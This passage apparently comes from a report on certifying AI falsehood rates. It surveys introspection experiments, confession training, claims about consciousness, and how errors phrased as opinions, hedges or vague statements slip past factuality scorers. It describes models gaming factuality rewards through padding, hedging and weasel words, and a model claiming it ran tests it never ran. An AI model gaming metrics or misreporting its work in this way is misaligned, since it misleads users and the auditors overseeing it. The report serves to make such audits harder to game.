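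Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on where in the network the researchers made the change, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. In one setting, injections also led it to report, in 29% of replies, feeling as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it.

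The models may be detecting only that something is unusual, not that their activations have changed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, they failed to distinguish these trials from the ones with changed activations.

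Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller open models showed no ability to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. Their answers had an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than an unaltered one) of 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. A simple classifier that read the activations of two of the models identified altered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that those two models' answers didn't reflect. A model trained specifically for the task got all 200 test runs right.

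How accurately models report on their internal states without being trained to do so depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% when they made it six layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A classifier could locate the change with 37.2% accuracy even in an untrained network, so the task may require little more than detecting an obvious trace of the change. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped Qwen 32B.

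Studies of self-prediction give somewhat more reason to trust self-reports. *Looking Inward* (Felix Binder and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and it did this better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. It did poorly when the answer would be long, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. But when another team asked models which sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than another model's.

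A success rate of 20% under favourable conditions gives an auditor little reason to believe a passing remark about a model's inner workings. The most capable models Lindsey tested did best, so newer models may be more reliable. In an ordinary audit, however, the auditor has no planted state to check the remark against.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as a minimal case of introspection. They don't accept a model's account of how it wrote a creative text as introspection. An auditor can look up the temperature in the configuration but has no record to compare with the account of creative writing.

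### Training models to confess

Some developers train models to admit misbehaviour. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The reward for honesty in the confession did not depend on task performance, so admitting a shortcut should not reduce a model's reward. The models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

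Another method, self-report fine-tuning, trains models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. In adversarial tests, those models also admitted hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* raises the concern that both methods could make a model worse at its normal work because they change the weights it uses for that work. Its method puts the honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model answers.

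Researchers can calculate how much misbehaviour confessions miss only if they already know about that misbehaviour. An auditor should therefore treat confessions as leads and check them against the log. For example, if a model confesses that it never ran the tests it reported, the auditor can easily confirm this.

A truthfulness rate should exclude confessions that users don't see. Suppose a model writes in its answer that it ran the tests, then correctly writes in a confession that it didn't. Counting both statements would give a rate of 50%, although the only one the user read was false.

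### Feelings and consciousness

There is no agreed test for whether a language model feels anything, but developers have published guidance on how models should discuss the subject. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious, and not to raise the topic unprompted. If a user pressed for an answer, the model was to acknowledge that the question is debated.

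Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also leaves open whether Claude has moral status. Anthropic declines to train Claude to deny this confidently, because it doesn't think the evidence supports such confidence. It also doesn't count Claude's statements about consciousness as evidence, since they may simply reflect what Claude read in training. Anthropic still records such statements, and it describes Claude Opus 5 as having a stable and mildly positive perception of its own circumstances, based partly on the model's ratings of its own sentiment. An auditor can confirm that the model gave those ratings but not that it felt anything.

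*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues against training models to deny inner states because, if the denials misrepresent the model, the training could also make its other self-reports less faithful. It cites an experiment in which training GPT-4o to write insecure code led to harmful behaviour on about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none. The experiment makes the worry plausible but doesn't test it, since writing insecure code is very different from denying feelings. Training a model to assert feelings would carry the same risk if the assertions were false.

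A scorer should mark both "I am conscious" and "I am not conscious" as unsettled, even though many people consider the denial obviously true. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, only about 3% of philosophers thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, though 39% thought that some future ones would be. An evaluator can mark both statements as unsettled and still reasonably consider the denial much more likely. But a certifier that scored the denial as true would be relying on a theory of consciousness that other experts reject. Lindsey's experiments don't help settle the question, because they were not designed to address subjective experience.

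Some statements about feelings also contain factual errors. "I love the heat pump in my own house" is false whether or not the model has feelings, because it has no house.

Pleasantries need a separate rule. Readers take "I'm happy to help" as politeness, so the auditor should class it with the statements that aren't truth-apt. If a model opens every answer with this phrase and then makes 20 factual claims, marking the phrase as unsettled widens the bounds by almost five percentage points. That alone would prevent such a model from being certified below 1%.

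### What to count and what access it requires

A model's claims about its actions, its abilities and product facts belong in the denominator, as do its promises once they fall due. An auditor with the right access can score nearly all of these true or false. The model's stated reasons and remarks about its inner processing also belong there, but they count as unsettled unless someone has run the experiment needed to check them. Unqualified claims about consciousness also count as unsettled. If the auditor left out all of these statements, a developer could lower the reported unscored risk by training a model to present its guesses as reports about itself.

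Anyone who can use a model can test what it says about its abilities, confidence and reasons, and whether it keeps promises it makes within a conversation. Checking claims about its actions requires the tool logs, and checking some claims about the product requires internal documentation. Evans and colleagues suggest that developers could share such material with certifiers who promise confidentiality. Experiments on inner states require access to the model's activations, which is available for open-weight models but requires the developer's permission for other models.

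A developer could give the auditor edited logs. The auditor can reduce that risk by running the search engine and other tools on its own server, which records every call, though a model may behave differently with unfamiliar tools. The auditor also has to know that customers use the same model it tested. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way to verify this remotely without trusting some of the hardware or software. They suggested occasional audits of the company and withdrawing certification from any developer that has deployed a different system.

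## Factual errors phrased as opinions, hedges or forecasts

Statement (h) in the heat-pump answer, "In my view, heat pumps stop working below freezing", is an engineering error with or without the words "In my view". An auditor who sorts statements by their wording would exclude it as an opinion, which would lower the measured falsehood rate.

Suppose a model's answers yield 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, a falsehood rate of 10%. The developer then retrains the model so that it phrases 60 of the false claims as opinions. If the auditor excludes opinions, 40 false claims remain among 940, and the rate falls to 4.3%, although nothing in the answers has become more accurate. To reach 4.3% honestly, the developer would have had to correct 57 errors. If a model has F false claims out of N and rephrases k of them, the new rate is:

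(F − k) / (N − k)

Rephrasing 91 of the 100 errors would leave 9 false claims among 909, just under 1%.

Excluding hedged answers has a similar effect even when nobody is trying to game the score. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The paper's figures imply that about 44% of answers overall were wrong. Dropping the hedged answers, about 17% of the total, would lower the reported error rate to 40%. The improvement is small because the models hedged only a quarter of their errors. A model that learned to hedge most of its errors would gain far more.

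### Six ways to phrase the same error

Each sentence below could carry the error in (h) past a filter that goes by wording.

| Form | Example | What the auditor has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion marker | "In my view, heat pumps stop working below freezing." | The rest of the sentence is a checkable claim |
| Presupposition | "It's a pity that heat pumps stop working below freezing." | The sentence takes the error for granted |
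| Evaluative wording | "A heat pump is a foolish buy, giving no heat in a frost." | The insult comes with a factual claim |
| Attribution | "Many say heat pumps stop working below freezing." | Readers may take the reported view as true |
| Vagueness | "Heat pumps have trouble with the cold." | The claim is too loose to refute |
| Forecast | "Heat pumps will go on failing in frosts until someone redesigns them." | "Go on" implies that they fail now |

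A presupposition survives when a sentence is negated. "It isn't a pity that heat pumps stop working below freezing" still implies that they do stop. A question such as "Why do heat pumps stop working below freezing?" carries the same presupposition, but VERIFY, the checking system in FactBench, discards questions.

*AFaCTA* (2024) counts an opinion as a factual claim if it explicitly presents verifiable facts. This rule is hard to apply to sentences like the paper's example "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", which may express a feeling about MIT or make a claim about university rankings that an evaluator can look up.

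*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies phrases like "many experts say" as weasel words, which sound authoritative but can't be verified. An extractor that keeps the attribution turns a sentence with such a phrase into a claim about what people say. If a few hundred people do say, wrongly, that heat pumps fail in frosts, a checker could mark the claim true while the reader believes the error.

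Factual errors are hardest to identify when they are phrased vaguely. An auditor can delete "in my view" from a sentence and check the claim that remains, but "Heat pumps have trouble with the cold" could mean several things. It is also partly right, since heat pumps become less efficient as the temperature drops.

People often phrase checkable claims as opinions. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) built FactSpan, a dataset of 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had rated, after using language models to filter out claims with too little text to assess. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 60% of the claims in the dataset as expressed as opinion and 40% as stated as fact. An auditor who excluded opinions by wording would therefore discard about 37,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated.

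The labels come from an old model, but Saju and colleagues checked 50 by hand and agreed with 48. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Even if all those errors were facts mislabelled as opinions, opinions would still make up 47% of the dataset. A greater limitation is that people made these claims and fact-checkers chose which ones to investigate, so the figure doesn't measure how often language models phrase errors this way.

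Saju and colleagues tested five language models as fact-checkers, and the models made more mistakes on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. Opinion wording alone is therefore a poor reason to treat a claim as uncheckable.

### Whether training pushes models towards opinion and vagueness

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model using a falsehood rate that excludes opinions and then measured whether its errors reappeared as opinions. Several similar experiments show that models readily exploit whatever a factuality score does not count.

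In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards calculated by VeriScore. They tried different combinations of rewards for precision, detail (the number of supported claims) and relevance. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
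|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores but the worst answers. The researchers found that the model had inflated its precision and detail scores with general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed the problem.

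This is padding with truths, which differs from hiding errors in opinions. But VeriScore ignores opinions and advice, so the model could also avoid a penalty for errors by phrasing them that way. Under the reward for precision and detail, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.5 per answer. Precision, detail and win rate cannot show whether the model dropped those claims, corrected them or reworded them into statements that VeriScore skips. Someone could find out by counting opinions and hedges in the answers before and after training.

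Other work has found similar weaknesses. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score over 80% on factual precision while conveying almost nothing. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) raised summaries' scores on most of the metrics they tested by adding sentences with no content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model can meet every criterion on a grading list while getting worse on qualities the list omits, such as factual precision.

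Training for factuality can also remove a lot of detail. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways of choosing the training data. With the best method, the share of supported claims in Mistral 7B's biographies rose from 30% to 77%, but the number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 10. A typical biography therefore went from roughly 19 supported claims to 8, and the model declined to write 29% of the biographies. Many readers would accept this loss of detail because unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2, but the percentage alone doesn't show it. The counts also don't show whether the remaining claims were vaguer.

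The closest test of hedging is *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to write long image captions and penalised errors that a judging model found by comparing the caption with the image. The researchers expected the model to avoid errors by writing "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", so they reduced the reward for captions with more than a set number of such phrases. Without this penalty, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words. The hedged captions were no more accurate, with 1.60 hallucinations each compared with 1.52.

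This result probably understates the pressure, because the judge was instructed in both runs to treat needless hedging as an error. But it compares two trained models and doesn't show how much either had changed from its starting point. Captions also contain few opinions.

Training on human ratings has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues studied two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. After training, weasel words were 26.8% more frequent in a simulated shop, and they also increased on two other benchmarks. But the models also made bolder claims. When Llama 3 8B had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it said that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. One caution is that people rarely agreed on which answers contained weasel words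 or the other faults in the study, with alphas between 0.03 and 0.18.

Most benchmarks encourage models to answer confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests which mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing over expressing doubt. A review of earlier research in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models favour decisiveness and use little hedging language. Current models may therefore be unlikely to phrase their errors as opinions. A certificate that excluded opinions and hedges would change that incentive, so if models don't shift towards such statements under today's benchmarks, that is only weak evidence that developers could ignore the loophole later.

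### Opinions in defamation and securities law

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). A newspaper columnist had suggested that Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio, lied under oath about a brawl at a 1974 match, and the newspaper argued that the column was opinion. The Court refused to create a separate constitutional exemption for opinions. It reasoned that someone who calls Jones a liar "in my opinion" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied, and can do as much damage as someone who leaves the phrase out.

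The decision still protects statements that nobody could prove false and those that no reasonable reader would take as fact, such as obvious exaggeration. It does not protect an accusation of perjury, because a court can compare the testimony with the evidence. By the same test, "In my view, heat pumps are ugly" is a pure opinion, while (h) is a factual claim despite its three added words.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies facts that the speaker hasn't disclosed. In one of its illustrations, a man writes that he thinks his neighbour must be an alcoholic, which could be defamatory because it suggests that he knows facts that support this. In another, he explains that he has seen the neighbour only twice, in a deck chair with a drink in his hand, and draws the same conclusion. That version isn't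 defamatory, because readers can see how little evidence he has.

An auditor could make the same distinction. If a model gives the factual claims behind its opinion, the auditor can score those claims and leave the judgment in E with the other statements that are not truth-apt. "In my view, your boiler is dangerous" gives no facts, so a reader will assume that the model has some. If the conversation contains nothing about the boiler's condition, that implied claim is false, even if the boiler turns out to be dangerous.

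*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) applied similar reasoning to statements made to investors. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had stated in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can be liable if the opinion contains a false fact. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a patented technology unavailable to competitors. If competitors also have the technology, the company could be liable even though it wrote "we believe".

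A company can also be liable for leaving out facts about the basis of its opinion. If it says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors may reasonably assume that it consulted a lawyer, and they could be misled if it never did. The same idea is useful for auditing a model's recommendations, since "I believe this is the cheapest tariff" suggests that the model compared tariffs. The idea has to be applied carefully, though, because investors expect a company to vet a formal filing, and users may expect much less from a chatbot.

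In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A trial court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and the journalist soon established that the story was false. The court also found that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages.

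A certifier shouldn't adopt that ruling's treatment of general warnings. Almost every chatbot displays a notice that it can make mistakes. If that notice meant its statements no longer counted as factual claims, almost no chatbot would have any false claims to count. A specific warning in the conversation is different because it identifies which statement the user should doubt.

### Scoring the claim inside the frame

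The simplest remedy for (h) is to delete "In my view" and score "heat pumps stop working below freezing". This agrees with the earlier default of treating "I think the sun is bright today" as a claim about the sun. The same approach applies to a recommendation, but it takes more work because the auditor has to separate the factual premises from the user's goals.

An extractor that deletes too much creates new errors. "Most heat pumps lose efficiency in cold weather" is true, but without "most" it becomes a claim about every heat pump. The extractor should delete words that describe the speaker's attitude, such as "I believe" and "in my view", and keep words that limit the claim, such as "most", "usually" and "in older houses". A statement that begins with "many say" needs two entries, one for whether many people hold the view and one for the view itself, but only the first is needed if the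 model makes clear that it doesn't endorse the view. Similarly, in defamation law, someone who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who made it.

To catch presuppositions, the extraction prompt can include the question of what a reader must accept for the sentence to make sense. But almost every sentence has presuppositions, and most are trivially true. "Your boiler is old", for example, presupposes that you have a boiler. If each of 20 claims added one trivially true presupposition, the falsehood rate of an answer with two errors would fall from 10% to 5%.

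The filter that Jiang and colleagues designed against padding could help. It starts from a list of statements that are almost certainly true of the subject, such as that the person in a biography exists. It then removes extracted claims that follow from the list or repeat each other. The filter would remove "You have a boiler" and keep "heat pumps stop working below freezing". However, the certifier would have to make more choices in advance, including which truths are too obvious to count.

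*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a rule that a hedged claim still counts as a claim. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim about X. The study gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. A judging model then checked whether each part of the answer went beyond the material.

Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce.

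| Check | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the rules | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| With a new category for correct answers that add an unsupported claim | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| With clearer rules, first judge | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| The same parts, stronger judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The judge and the human could easily tell whether an answer made a claim, but they struggled when a correct answer slightly overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". Of the 12 disagreements in the second check, Mohammadi attributed five to the human labels and three to the judge, and considered four borderline. The first judge found an added claim in 25% of the covered parts of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, while the stronger judge found one in 56%.

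The samples were small and had only one human labeller, and the agreement figures cover all the rules together, so they don't show how well the hedge rule works by itself. The study also tested whether the supplied material supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The rule is still a sensible default for a falsehood rate, but an auditor who adopts it should publish separate agreement figures for hedged statements and have a second judge score a sample.

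### Testing the scorer with paired phrasings

An auditor can measure the loophole by running the same 100 false claims through the scoring system twice, first as flat statements and then as opinions. If the system catches 90 of the flat statements and 30 of the opinions, it misses 60 more errors when the claims are worded as opinions. The auditor can then revise the extraction prompt until the gap is small, before scoring any model.

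*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) shows that such pairs can be produced in bulk. It restated 191,817 claims in five styles and used a language model to check whether each new version still answered the same true-or-false question. In the authoritative style, 97.2% passed. The consensus style had the lowest pass rate, 80.8%, possibly because saying that everyone believes a claim can easily turn it into a claim about belief. An auditor would have to discard the failures and add "in my view" and forecast versions, which the five styles don't include.

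Auditors can also use pairs to test the model. After it produces (h), they can ask in a fresh conversation whether heat pumps work below freezing. A flat "no" suggests that the opinion in the first answer was a factual error. If the model instead answers with a flat "yes", the first answer is still at fault, because the user who read it never saw the second.

### Limits on the unscored share

Every filter will miss some errors, so the certifier also needs to check what share of statements the auditor excludes. Suppose the 1,000 claims in the opening example come with 200 genuine value judgments. The auditor excludes 200 of the 1,200 statements (16.7%) before the retraining and 260 (21.7%) afterwards. A 20% cap on the excluded share would block the certificate, even though the falsehood rate fell.

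The developer could meet the cap by adding 100 trivial truths. The unscored share would fall to exactly 20% (260 of 1,300), and the falsehood rate would fall again, to 3.8% (40 of 1,040). The certifier therefore has to remove irrelevant and trivial claims before calculating either figure. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and found irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

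A single cap would also unfairly penalize models used for advice, because questions about which boiler to buy call for more value judgments than questions about how boilers work. The certifier could set a separate cap for each kind of question, based on how much of several existing models' output is excluded on the same prompts. If the cap were based on one developer's earlier models, that developer could secure a high cap by starting with a high exclusion rate.

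*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a way to reduce the incentive during training. Its reward merges duplicate claims and gives more weight to those central to the answer. It also penalises claims that the checker can't settle as heavily as refuted ones, so replacing a falsehood with something uncheckable doesn't increase the reward. Treating unsettled claims as false would be too harsh for a published falsehood rate. The penalty also misses any error that the extractor has already discarded as an opinion.

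The most reliable check is to have people read a random sample of the excluded statements. In the example, 60 of the 260 exclusions contain a false claim, so a sample of 100 should include about 23. The auditor can then estimate that about 60 false claims belong in the count, which restores the rate to 100 in 1,000, or 10%. JSFactCheckBench paid $7.50 per claim for three annotators, so the sample would cost $750 at that rate.

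If an auditor finds no hidden errors in 300 randomly chosen excluded statements, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all excluded statements contain one. Reviewers will disagree about some statements, as trained annotators did about roughly one sentence in eight in Metropolitansky and Larson's test. At least two people should therefore read each statement, and the auditor should report how the result changes if every disputed statement counts as a hidden error.

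### Sincere uncertainty

A developer could object that these rules punish honesty. Suppose a boiler dates from 2001. One model states flatly that it dates from 1998, and another answers, "I think it's from 1998, but I'm not certain." If each answer counts as one false claim, the second model gets no credit for hedging, and a developer training against the score has no reason to preserve the hedging.

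That would be a loss for users, because a well-placed hedge can stop people from accepting an error. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedges were added to only the turns where an AI system was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. The test covered only 36 hedged turns. Real hedges are also less well placed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%.

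Exempting hedged claims from scoring is still a mistake, because they are more likely to be false. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers. Users also could not rely on hedges to spot errors, since three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

A better approach is to count the hedged error in the falsehood rate and give credit for the hedge in a separate calibration score. This requires knowing how much confidence readers hear in each phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a lexicon that pairs hedging expressions with a range of perceived confidence, but the estimates come from language models, so an auditor would want to check them with people. If readers take "probably" to mean 70% and a flat statement to mean 95%, a false claim has a Brier loss of 0.49 with "probably" and 0.90 without it. A model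 that hedges its false claims therefore gets a better calibration score than one that states the same claims flatly, but the same falsehood rate. "In my view" earns credit only if readers hear it as a sign of doubt.

Some hedges change the claim itself, and the auditor should score what the model asserted. "The fault is in either the pump or the thermostat" is true if the thermostat has failed, so the auditor shouldn't split the sentence and mark the half about the pump as false. The model shouldn't get much credit for covering every possibility, though, as in "The fault is somewhere in the heating system," which is safe because it excludes almost nothing.

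An uncertain model can also give a less specific answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes a method that replaces uncertain details with broader statements, using a threshold to control how much detail the model gives up for reliability. For example, a model unsure whether a boiler dates from 1998 or 2001 could say the boiler is more than 20 years old. That answer is useful, and the falsehood rate should count it as true. If the user needs the exact year to find a spare part, the model can say it doesn't know, which adds no false claim.
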